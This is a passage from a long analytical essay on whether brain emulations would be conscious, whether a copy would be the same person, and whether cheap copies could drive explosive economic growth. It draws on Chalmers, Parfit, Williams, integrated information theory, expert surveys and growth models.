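The operation could still test whether matching a brain's spikes is enough to preserve what it does. If the chips matched every spike of the neurons they replaced and the patient complained that colours were fading, the surgeons would learn that something besides spikes matters. This wouldn't count against Chalmers's principle, because the surgeons would have failed to preserve the brain's functional organisation. But anyone planning to build a mind from a model of spikes would have to reconsider the plan.

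### Could a rational person be so wrong?

Because the experiment doesn't help, the argument depends heavily on the sixth premise. Chalmers presents it as an empirical regularity that conscious beings can generally judge their experiences correctly unless they are distracted or irrational. But all the known cases are people and animals with ordinary brains, and none is half silicon like Joe. A sceptic who distrusts Robot's reports needs a reason to trust Joe's, since the same kind of process produces both.

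Some people also seem badly wrong about their own experience. Blind patients with Anton syndrome, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is plainly failing too. Mogensen (2025) finds merit in Block's objection in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his functional organisation is normal, but whether that is enough is the question in dispute. Mogensen still finds Joe's situation so bizarre that he wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

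The dancing qualia argument is open to a simpler objection. Schwitzgebel (2010) points out in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that if the switched circuit is at the back of the brain and sends the same signals forward, it is not absurd to think that introspection would miss a real change. Some neuroscientists hold that activity in the visual areas can produce experience without being available for report. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers fading qualia the better of his two arguments.

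Mogensen's own reply accepts the sixth premise and tries to avoid the choice between fading and vanishing. He compares Joe to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that a bronze statue stands there, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Similarly, if an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, the pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still *brain* activity. On this view, there is no fact halfway along about whether Joe is conscious. He never has a faint pink experience that he mistakes for a bright red one, so he is not a counterexample to the premise.

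This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. It also requires experience to belong to the brain's activity as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace all the visual neurons first, and Joe would lose his visual experience but keep his auditory experience, without noticing the change. Chalmers can't easily object to this second requirement, because he accepts a view of this kind about the unity of experience. Mogensen has shown that someone who thinks a copy would feel nothing doesn't have to accept that a case like Joe's would occur, though he hasn't shown that a copy would feel nothing.

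The fourth premise has critics as well. Mogensen discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez in which the vividness of experience, *H*, changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

where *L* reflects how many neurons are active. At *L* = 0, vividness settles at 1. As *L* falls to −1/4, it declines only to about 0.71. With any further fall, the only level at which it can settle is zero. The loss of one neuron could then tip someone from fairly vivid experience into none, although the law itself has no jump. Mogensen answers that nobody has given a reason to think experience obeys such an equation. *H* also has to pass through every value between 0.71 and zero, so a faded Joe would still exist, if only briefly.

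### Three reasons a program might feel nothing

Searle argued that simulating a process does not reproduce its effects. A computer that simulates a storm does not get wet, and one that simulates a stomach does not digest food. He thought that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, so he saw no reason to expect consciousness from a program that only simulates what a brain does.

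Functionalists reply that simulating some processes reproduces them. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one contributor points out that a simulated calculator really adds. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agrees with Searle that a simulated storm makes nothing wet, concedes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) that simulating a computation means carrying it out. Together, the two examples leave open whether a simulated brain would be conscious. The answer depends on whether consciousness is more like rain, which a simulation only represents, or addition, which it performs.

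Integrated information theory gives a more exact reason. Its founder, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Φ (phi) is the theory's measure of this power. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three networks, each with three on-off units, that behave identically and pass through equivalent sequences of states. The networks differ in their wiring and in their Φ. On this analysis, the third network splits into separate pieces with hardly any integration.

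A network with loops, in which later parts act back on earlier ones, can have a high Φ. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recounts an example of a larger network without loops that gives the same outputs but has a Φ of zero. A digital computer simulating a brain is supposed to be a similar case on a much larger scale, because Φ depends on how the chips affect one another, whatever program they run. Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness* that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". The same program might be conscious on hardware built with the brain's pattern of connections, but it would say the same things on both machines.

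A functionalist can use this last point to object to the theory. If Φ can vary without changing anything a system says or does, then we can't infer Φ from what the system says. Yet researchers who test theories of consciousness in people rely on those people's reports of what they experience. Tononi could answer that reports and causal structure are reliably correlated in human brains. That is reasonable, but it provides no independent way to check what the theory implies about computers.

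Seth defends a version of biological naturalism in which only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that brains have no clean division between software and hardware. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of harmful chemicals, which ties its signalling to its own survival. He also thinks that emotions and the sense of self arise from predictions the brain makes about the state of the body in order to keep it alive. If so, experience may depend on life at every level, down to the way each cell maintains itself.

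These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could build Chalmers's chips. Chalmers answers that his principle concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation, so if silicon cannot share it, the principle is still true but does not apply to silicon. This defence of the principle doesn't help a forecaster, whose predictions require the copies to exist.

The functionalist can also reply to Seth that nitric oxide and self-maintenance either affect what the brain does or they don't. If they do, an emulation could in principle include their effects, though it would have to work at the more detailed levels on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. If they don't, the problem raised by Joe's case returns, because removing them would change his experience without changing his beliefs about it. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth cites might not be unique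 to living systems, in which case some machines could have them. Seth says that his arguments make functionalism less plausible without disproving it.

### What a survey of experts found

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 about computer systems with subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise.

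The respondents' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible in principle. The mean was 86.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.4 points, and the most common answer was 100 percent. The median was 88 percent for brain simulations and 70 percent for machine-learning systems. Respondents put the chance that anyone will ever create a digital mind lower, at 73 percent.

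Caviola and Saad found many of their respondents through research groups on digital minds, and they warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider such minds plausible or important. A broader group might well be less confident. They cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, with 36 percent accepting or leaning towards it. Karnofsky supports his view with a different figure, that 56.5 percent of philosophers are physicalists, meaning roughly that they think the mind is physical. He expects the vast majority of them to agree that a detailed simulation would be conscious. But a physicalist can also agree with Searle that simulating a physical process, such as digestion, does not reproduce it.

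Even a perfectly representative survey would be weaker evidence than a test. Astronomers' agreement on the date of an eclipse is strong evidence because their earlier predictions were correct. No expert on digital minds has had a prediction checked in this way. The respondents' opinions are also not independent. One reason they gave was the gradual replacement of neurons, and if Chalmers's argument has a flaw, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. The survey is good evidence that informed people take conscious copies seriously, but much weaker evidence that such copies are possible.

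### Setting two theories against each other

Researchers can test theories of consciousness on people, who can report what they see. The Cogitate consortium ran a large test of this kind on IIT and its rival, global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a leading role. The two theories disagree about copies. Stanislas Dehaene, a prominent proponent of the workspace theory, sees no reason why a simulation of the appropriate brain architecture would not be conscious.

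*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes how supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds at a time. The team scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, measured magnetic fields from the brains of another 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the skulls of the other 34, who had epilepsy.

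The workspace theorists predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The IIT theorists predicted activity towards the back of the brain for as long as the picture was visible, with visual areas there staying synchronised.

Each theory passed some tests and failed others. The prefrontal cortex carried information about whether a picture showed a face or an object, but hardly any about which way a face was turned, though participants could plainly see it. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes stayed active for as long as the picture lasted, as IIT required, but the sustained synchrony did not appear. Its absence is slightly weaker evidence against IIT because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where the team needed to look. The consortium declared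 no winner. Another team has since published a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

The experiment is impressive because its results could have counted against both theories, and they did, but its bearing on copies is limited. Ferrante and colleagues tested the theories' predictions about where and when activity occurs in a human brain, because the central ideas, Φ and the workspace itself, are hard to test directly. If such a prediction fails, a theorist can keep the central idea and apply it to another part of the brain. More importantly, every participant had a living brain made of neurons, with a brain's organisation and causal structure. These features always occur together in people, so no comparison between people can show which of them consciousness requires.

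Human experiments can still provide indirect evidence about copies. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that, however sophisticated machines become, the dispute over computer consciousness will depend on which theory best explains consciousness in humans. Such experiments are probably the best hope, but they have a limit, as invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose someone thinks IIT and the workspace theory are equally likely and considers no others. If IIT is true, she is sure that a copy on an ordinary computer feels nothing. If the workspace theory is true, she gives a 60 percent chance that a workspace produces consciousness in any material and a 40 percent chance that the material must be alive. Her probability that the copy is conscious is then 30 percent.

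Suppose a future experiment gives a result ten times as likely if the workspace theory is true as if IIT is true. Her probability for the workspace theory rises to 91 percent, and her probability that the copy is conscious rises to about 55 percent. More results of the same kind could bring the second probability close to 60 percent but never above it. To go higher, she would need a reason to think that the material makes no difference, which would require returning to the thought experiment about Joe at the basketball game and deciding whether she finds his case believable.

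## Would a copy be the same person, and does the forecast depend on it?

Even a conscious copy might be a different person from the original. Measurements can't settle the question, because people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the two are the same person. The growth forecast doesn't depend on the answer, but it may depend on what people believe, because those who expect a brain scan to kill them are unlikely to volunteer for one.

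### Two men with Guy Fawkes's memories

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in the 1950s that having a person's memories is not enough to make someone that person. In an essay he later reprinted in *Problems of the Self* (Williams, 1973), a man called Charles wakes up with a new character and claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Every claim that historians can check fits Fawkes's life, and some of the others explain facts that had puzzled them. A reader might conclude that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body.

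But the same thing could have happened to Charles's brother Robert at the same time. They can't both be Fawkes, because two things that are identical to a third are identical to each other, and Charles and Robert are two different men. Nothing could determine which was the real Fawkes, so Williams concludes that both have merely become like him. Charles is related to Fawkes in the same way whether or not Robert changes too, so Williams thinks that Charles has merely become like Fawkes even if he is the only one to change.

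Two people can live in exactly similar houses without living in the same house. Williams held that only the body lets us draw this distinction for people, because saying that two men have the same character just means that their characters are exactly alike.

Williams admits that his last step is not a proof. Someone could reply that Charles is Fawkes as long as he has no rival, but then whether Charles is Fawkes depends on what happens to Robert, who may be in another town. The reply has even odder results for software. If a technician paused an uploaded woman's program and restarted it, she would survive, but if he started two copies, she would cease to exist.

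The lecture notes *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) raise a different objection, that a body might also split into two working halves. Amoebas and the human embryos that become identical twins split this way. If the objection is right, duplication is a problem for any theory of how things last through time, and Williams has given no special reason to identify people by their bodies.

### Parfit's traveller to Mars

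Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, concluded from such cases that identity matters less than people think. In a story he published in 1984, he steps into a scanner on Earth that records the state of all his cells while destroying his brain and body. A machine on Mars then builds a replica from new matter, and the replica remembers stepping into the scanner. Many readers consider this a fast way to travel.

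In a second version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so that he has only days to live. He can talk to his replica on Mars, who will feel nothing when the man on Earth has his heart attack and will live for another forty years. Parfit's verdict, quoted by Weaver and Turri in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, is that "he is one person, and I am another", even though the machine on Mars did exactly the same thing in both versions.

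Parfit's reasoning is clearest in a case about brain surgery. Suppose he would survive if surgeons moved half of his brain into a new body and destroyed the other half. Now suppose they instead move each half into a different new body, and both operations succeed. Each of the resulting people is related to him just as the single survivor would have been. He cannot be both of them, for Williams's reason, and there is no ground for saying he is one rather than the other. But it would be strange to think this outcome is as bad as death, when the only difference from the first case is that a second operation also succeeded.

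*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) quotes Parfit's conclusion that "personal identity is not what matters". He held that a relation he called R matters instead. It consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and overlapping chains of these links. One person can stand in this relation to two later people. On this view, the dying man on Earth should regard his replica's future as about as good as his own survival.

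Each survivor of the surgery has half of the original living brain, but the replica has none of it, so Parfit needs a further claim to extend his conclusion from the surgery to the replica. He thought the cause of the psychological links made no difference. A reader can accept what he says about the surgery and reject this further claim.

Animalists, for example, believe that people are biological organisms. An organism cannot travel as a radio signal, so in their view the scanner kills the traveller, and uploading would kill him too. *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) discusses the main challenge to animalism, which is that people could apparently survive a brain transplant but no animal could. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, most people would expect her to wake up there, but the organism seems to have stayed behind and lost an organ. Some animalists answer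 that an animal's psychology may help determine where the animal goes. If so, she could go with her living brain, but this doesn't imply that anyone could survive as a file.

An animalist can still agree with Parfit about what matters. She can hold that the traveller dies and the replica is someone else, but that the traveller has little reason to mind. The remaining disagreement is about values, specifically whether the traveller's own survival is important.

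### One operation described in two ways

Williams returned to the subject in *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970), with a case that seems to undermine his earlier view and then seems to support it. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that swaps the information in their brains. Afterwards, the experimenter will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. Before the operation, he asks A and B to choose, selfishly, which body should get which treatment.

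Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, and the experimenter gives it to A's body instead. The person in B's body, who has A's memories, complains that he chose the opposite to avoid this pain. The person in A's body, who has B's memories, is delighted. It seems that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A was wise to request the money for the body that would have his memories, but unlucky not to get his way.

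Williams then tells a different story. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that you will forget this conversation, and then everything else you remember. He will give you false memories copied from the brain of another living person. You would probably still be afraid of the pain, since people can suffer while confused about who they are, and the loss of your mind would frighten you as well.

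But this is the same operation, described from A's side. To find where A's fear should stop, Williams breaks it into six cases, each of which ends with the torture of A's body:

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A also undergoes changes of character.
3. A acquires invented memories as well.
4. The new memories and character fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, which stays as it was.
6. B's brain also receives A's memories and character.

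A clearly has reason to fear the first case, and no later step seems to remove that reason. The fifth and sixth cases differ only in what happens to B. So if the person in A's body is no longer A in the sixth case, he was not A in the fifth either, and A must have disappeared earlier in the list.

Williams argues that the natural reply, that the middle cases are borderline and have no definite answer, doesn't help A. Someone who knows that one person in his group of five will be hurt can be partly afraid, because either he will be hurt or he won't. But A can't form any expectation of a pain that is neither definitely his nor definitely someone else's. Williams thinks it is even worse to settle the matter by convention, as lawyers may do with the ownership of property, because a convention gives A no basis for deciding whether to be afraid. Williams ended up unsure what it would be wise to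 choose, and wrote that he found this "rather disturbing".

### Can intuitions serve as data?

The two stories contradict each other, like Norton's two arguments about the helicopter rotor. Williams looked for the mistake in one of them and could not find it. The second story speaks to "you" throughout and hardly mentions the other person, but he saw no reason why either feature should mislead readers. If readers' verdicts depend on how someone tells the story, their verdict on a single version is weak evidence about who survives. Wilkes objected to what such stories leave out, but these two contradict each other even though their facts are complete.

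Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, examines Williams's suggestion that imagining the operation from the inside favours the body, while imagining it from the outside favours the mind. Some people may not feel this conflict. The experiments in *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* tested for inconsistent judgements and found none. Participants seemed to think that survival requires very little. This is some evidence that the intuitions aren't biased, although consistent judgements can still be wrong.

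### What a complete record would leave open

Suppose that investigators had a perfect record of Parfit's second case, including the path of every atom and every thought that the two men had. After reading it, an animalist would say that the traveller was still on Earth. Someone who thinks that personal identity depends on psychology might say that he was in both places, or that there was no longer a single traveller. Both views predict the same record, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

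In an ordinary dispute about identity, people are missing a fact. If a stranger claims to be a woman's missing husband, a record of where his body had been would settle the matter. In Parfit's case, no such fact is missing. Some philosophers believe there is a further fact, perhaps about a soul, that a physical and psychological record would leave out, but Parfit thought there was none. He compared the question to asking whether a club that re-forms years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club or a new one, when someone who knows its whole history has nothing more to discover.

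A copy's opinion about whether it is the same person as the original would reflect what the original believed, so it would not help settle the question. In a survey of people who work on preserving the dead, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for uploading would be enthusiastic, while an emulation of a sceptic would probably be distressed.

Tests of behaviour wouldn't settle whether a copy is the same person either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), finds no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone's actions and a second copy of that person. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* nevertheless proposes to end the debate about uploading with a calculation. The calculation would compare a person's states of mind a day before and a day after uploading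 with two states, also two days apart, of someone who hadn't been uploaded. The result might show how well uploading preserved something like Parfit's relation R. But two equally good copies would get the same score, and Williams's argument shows that they can't both be the original.

### What people believe about copies

Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive being copied. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 1,000 academic philosophers answered a question about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 percent chose "survival", and 18.4 percent gave other answers. Opinion was closer on a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40.1 percent for death and 35.2 percent for survival. Doubts about whether a program would be conscious may explain some of the difference, though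 the comparison is rough because more philosophers answered the teletransporter question. Only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey.

In the first experiment of *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024), 350 people recruited online imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain. They then said whether the original, the copy, both or neither was "you" at the end. When the original stayed alive and the story described the copy only from the outside, 87 percent chose the original and 13 percent chose both.

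In the version closest to destructive uploading, the scientists kill the original before the copy wakes. Here 11 percent chose the copy and 13 percent chose both. When a follow-up also described what it was like to wake up as the copy, the figures rose to 29 and 32 percent. The share who thought they lived on in the copy went from about a quarter to about three-fifths, although the scientists did the same thing in both versions. But participants in the follow-up read that they felt they were in the copy's body, which comes close to giving them the answer.

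The result also complicates Williams's suggestion about points of view. Imagining the operation from the inside favoured the body in his story, but the copy in this one. Participants may have sided with whichever person they were imagining themselves to be.

When no original is left, many people accept that two copies can both be the original person, which Williams thought absurd. De Freitas and Rips told 138 participants about Derek, whose teletransporter sends him to two houses at once, and 62 percent said that both arrivals were Derek. In an earlier experiment by Weaver and Turri, 35 of 50 people gave a similar answer. De Freitas and Rips doubt that people really think of one person as two. When they asked another 131 participants which arrival could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57 percent still said both. Their doubt is better supported by another result: of 103 people who tried to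 imagine being in both houses, only 26 percent reported imagining two consciousnesses at once. *Folk concepts of person and identity* raises a further doubt about whether such experiments can separate the belief that two people are the same person from the belief that they are exactly alike.

People with a personal stake in uploading are more hopeful. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Thirteen (59 percent) mostly or fully expected that the best possible emulation would revive them and continue their experience, and 3 (14 percent) leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and 4 (18 percent) mostly or fully expected that it would not. Respondents with no interest in preservation for themselves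 answered as they thought someone who had signed up would. The sample is tiny, and people who doubt that preservation can work are unlikely to work in the field.

*The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* asked how much people cared about their future selves instead of whether those selves would be the same person, which is closer to Parfit's question. 43 percent claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The report's author found this baffling and wondered whether they would accept a risk to their lives now as readily as the same risk to the future upload. None of these surveys recorded a real choice.

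### A copy for one day's work

A laboratory would get the same results from a copy of Jennifer Doudna whether the copy was Doudna or a new person with her memories. But beliefs about identity may affect how many copies are made, because people would have to agree to be scanned and copied, and perhaps to end a copy when its work is done.

Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* begins with a woman called Alice, who has surgeons remove and slice her brain so it can be scanned. She then tells a sceptical friend by video that she simply fell asleep and woke up somewhere else. Karnofsky imagines that adventurous and terminally ill people go first, and that others follow their friends or take jobs that require a scan.

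People might accept a scan without being sure that they would survive it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the copy would be her, and expects the copy to live for 100 years. If she cares only about her own years of life, the scan gives her an expected 30 years. She should refuse it if she has 40 healthy years left and accept it if she has one.

In the second sketch, a digital person orders a temporary copy to help finish a report, goes to sleep, and wakes up as the copy. The other version explains by video that the copy should write the first half, enjoy a good dinner and go to sleep. Only the other version will wake up the next day, with no memory of the copy's work. The copy protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The other version replies that this is just like an ordinary night's sleep, except that one day's memories are lost.

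Parfit imagined dividing his mind during an exam to try two solutions at once, then reuniting it to write down the better one. He thought it natural to call both streams of thought his. The temporary copy's day is never merged into the other version's life, so the copy loses more than Parfit would. If relation R (psychological connectedness and continuity) is what matters, the loss resembles forgetting a day, but if the copy became a separate person on waking, she is being asked to die that night.

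Karnofsky's copy can also retire to a community of copies who run very slowly, or stay at full speed, in which case neither she nor the original may make temporary copies again. Both options would greatly change the cost of her labour. A copy who stops after a day uses one day of computing, while one who works for a day and then retires for forty years of her own experience uses about 14,600 days more. Running her slowly spreads this cost over a longer period, but reduces it only if computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

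Widespread reluctance might not limit the population much, because employers would need few volunteers. If one biologist in a thousand agreed to have temporary copies made, employers could copy her a million times, and faithful copies would start with her opinions. The forecast therefore depends less on what most people believe than on whether some skilled people are willing. Even willing people might change their minds when they wake up as the copy, as Karnofsky's character does. The law could matter more than anyone's beliefs about identity. If courts treated ending a copy as killing, an employer who wanted one day's work might have to pay for a lifetime of computing.

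## Would cheap copies make the economy grow explosively?

Cheap copies could keep economic growth accelerating, but only if new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly and little of the economy's output depends on things that can't be copied, such as land. The available estimates suggest that an economy able to copy every kind of worker would meet both conditions, but that its growth would accelerate much more gradually than in Karnofsky's worked example. The initial growth rate would depend on the cost of running a copy, and estimates of that cost differ by a factor of at least ten million.

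### A hundred people and a Duplicator

Karnofsky's toy economy starts with 100 people, who raise productivity by 5 percent a year, and a copy costs 10 units of goods. Suppose that twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so that 200 people would raise productivity by 10 percent a year. If they spend everything they produce on copies, the economy grows like this:

| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Growth since the previous year |
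|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 116 | 15.5% |
| 3 | 122 | 1.11 | 135 | 16.6% |
| 4 | 135 | 1.18 | 159 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 151 | 1.25 | 189 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 302 | 2.01 | 607 | 33% |
| 15 | 1,085 | 5.93 | 6,429 | 97% |

The first few years look like an ordinary boom, but by year 20 output is about 8 billion units.

If copies and ideas arrive continuously instead of once a year, output becomes infinite on a definite date. Let *n* be the population in hundreds and *A* the output per person:

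d*A*/d*t* = 0.05*nA*,  d*n*/d*t* = 0.1*An*

Dividing the first equation by the second gives d*A*/d*n* = 0.5. Both quantities start at 1, so *A* = (1 + *n*)/2. Putting this into the second equation gives d*n*/d*t* = 0.05*n*(1 + *n*), which has the solution

*n* / (1 + *n*) = ½*e*^(0.05*t*)

The left side approaches 1 as the population grows and would reach it only if the population were infinite. The right side reaches 1 when *t* = 20 ln 2, or about 13.9 years.

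The table never reaches infinity because everything in it happens in yearly steps. Roodman points out that real innovations also take time to spread. Such delays rule out an infinite economy, but not an extremely large one.

Changing the numbers changes when the explosion happens but doesn't prevent it. If people spend only half their output on copies and consume the rest, output becomes infinite after 20 years. If they spend all of it but a copy costs 100 units instead of 10, that happens after about 40 years. No price, however high, would prevent it, which is a good reason to examine the example's other assumptions.

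Karnofsky also ran a version in which the population grew exponentially regardless of economic output. That version continued for about a thousand simulated years without producing numbers too large for his spreadsheet. The results therefore depend heavily on the link from output to population, but both versions leave out most of what might slow growth.

### Harder ideas and scarce land

In a footnote, Karnofsky acknowledges that the first few ideas may be easier to find than the next few. His example ignores this, and it also ignores land, minerals and energy. Both are easy to add. Let *L* be the number of copies, together with the machines they work with, and let *A* again measure productivity:

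growth rate of *A* = *cL* / *A*ᵇ

growth rate of *L* = *kA* / *L*ᵃ

The constants *c* and *k* set the pace, and *k* is higher when copies are cheaper. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 3, then each time productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. The exponent *a* is the share of output that goes to inputs nobody can multiply. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the copies and machines raises output by only 87 percent, because they share the same land. Setting both exponents to zero gives Karnofsky's example again.

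Call the two growth rates *g*(*A*) and *g*(*L*). More copies speed up the growth of productivity, while harder ideas slow it down, so *g*(*A*) rises only when *g*(*L*) is greater than *b* times *g*(*A*). Similarly, *g*(*L*) rises only when *g*(*A*) is greater than *a* times *g*(*L*). For both to rise, the ratio *g*(*A*)/*g*(*L*) must lie between *a* and 1/*b*. That is possible only if *a* is less than 1/*b*, or

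*ab* < 1

From any starting point, the ratio moves towards (1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*), which lies between the two limits exactly when *ab* is below 1. In that case, growth accelerates without limit and, in theory, reaches infinity in a finite time. If *ab* equals 1, growth settles to a steady rate, and if *ab* is above 1, it eventually slows down. The price of a copy does not appear in these conditions.

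The best-known estimates of *b* are from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They divided the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. In the United States since 1930, research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year while the economy's overall productivity has risen by about 1.5 percent, which makes *b* a little over 3. Their 2017 working paper gives 3.4. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a later figure that implies about 3.1.

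If *b* is 3, growth explodes when *a* is 0.1, because *ab* is then 0.3. When *a* is one third, *ab* is 1, which is the borderline. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the same condition in another form and think that labour and capital together easily meet it today, though they give no figure for the share of land.

The condition also explains why growth is not exploding now. Roughly two thirds of output is paid to workers, and a richer society does not produce more workers, so *a* is about two thirds or higher and *ab* is about 2. With a Duplicator, output could buy more workers, and *a* would fall to the share paid for land and other natural resources.

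The value of *b* is much less certain than a single figure suggests. Bloom and colleagues found 0.2 for computer chips, about 1 to 2 for individual firms and 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. Almost any economy would pass the test if all research were like chip research, but *a* would have to be below 0.14 if it were like corn research. In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) accept that research effort has grown much faster than productivity, but they reject the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, mainly on evidence from American farming. If they are right, explosive growth is easier to achieve than these estimates imply.

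Even an economy that passes the test may accelerate slowly. In Karnofsky's example, once growth has settled into its long-run pattern, output has to quadruple for the growth rate to double. With *b* at 3 and *a* at 0.1, output has to rise about a hundredfold. With those values, the economy would have to become about 18 million times larger to go from doubling every year to doubling every month, the two rates Karnofsky mentions. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now and build on roughly a hundred times as much land before running out of sunlight and habitable ground. Unless copies learned to produce far more from the same resources, the economy would probably reach those limits before it was doubling every month.

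### Twelve thousand years of growth

Karnofsky's main historical evidence for the feedback loop is Roodman's growth model. The model's data begin in 10,000 BCE with a world output of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, calculated by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by $400 each, roughly what it takes to stay alive. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, to about $74 trillion, whereas early doublings probably took thousands of years.

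Roodman built chance into his model to allow for events like the Black Death, and simulated thousands of possible histories. In the simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output became infinite was 2047, give or take 16 years. He had hoped adding chance would make an explosion merely possible, but the probability that one never comes was 1 in 10^69 in the model. That number assumes the model is correct, which is the main thing in doubt.

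Roodman tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to the data before a given date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions each time, so the model underestimates the Industrial Revolution. It also overestimates growth since 1990. Roodman also tried a related model in which growth uses up natural resources, and in that model the explosion turned into a collapse.

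An earlier forecast of this kind failed. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve had fitted nearly two thousand years of data, but the growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. A commenter on Roodman's post argued that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, and that nobody should be surprised when they do.

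Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043. He prefers models in which ideas get harder to find. Steady growth in these models requires an exponentially growing population, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising. The same models would allow explosive growth if output could once again increase the population.

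This explanation accounts for both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. But we would also expect steady growth if institutions such as courts and property rights determined how fast economies grow, in which case copying workers might achieve much less. The modern data therefore do little to separate the two explanations. Older data support the feedback loop somewhat more, but they are also the least reliable. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. They themselves give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100.

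### The weakest link

The condition *ab* < 1 treats *a* as fixed, but a scarce input's share can rise. If copies and machines became extremely plentiful, whatever they could not replace might become the most valuable thing in the economy. An economy could start with *a* at 0.1 and later see it rise past the borderline of one third.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, develop this objection for automation. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential, like links in a chain. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and they set it at 0.3, which means quite badly. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

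(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti estimate that work anyone could do remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of the economy. Making that third infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth. If machines took over 95 percent of the economy, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the remaining 5 percent. They suggest that this 5 percent might include running a kindergarten, rewiring an old building, or helping a patient with dementia through the night.

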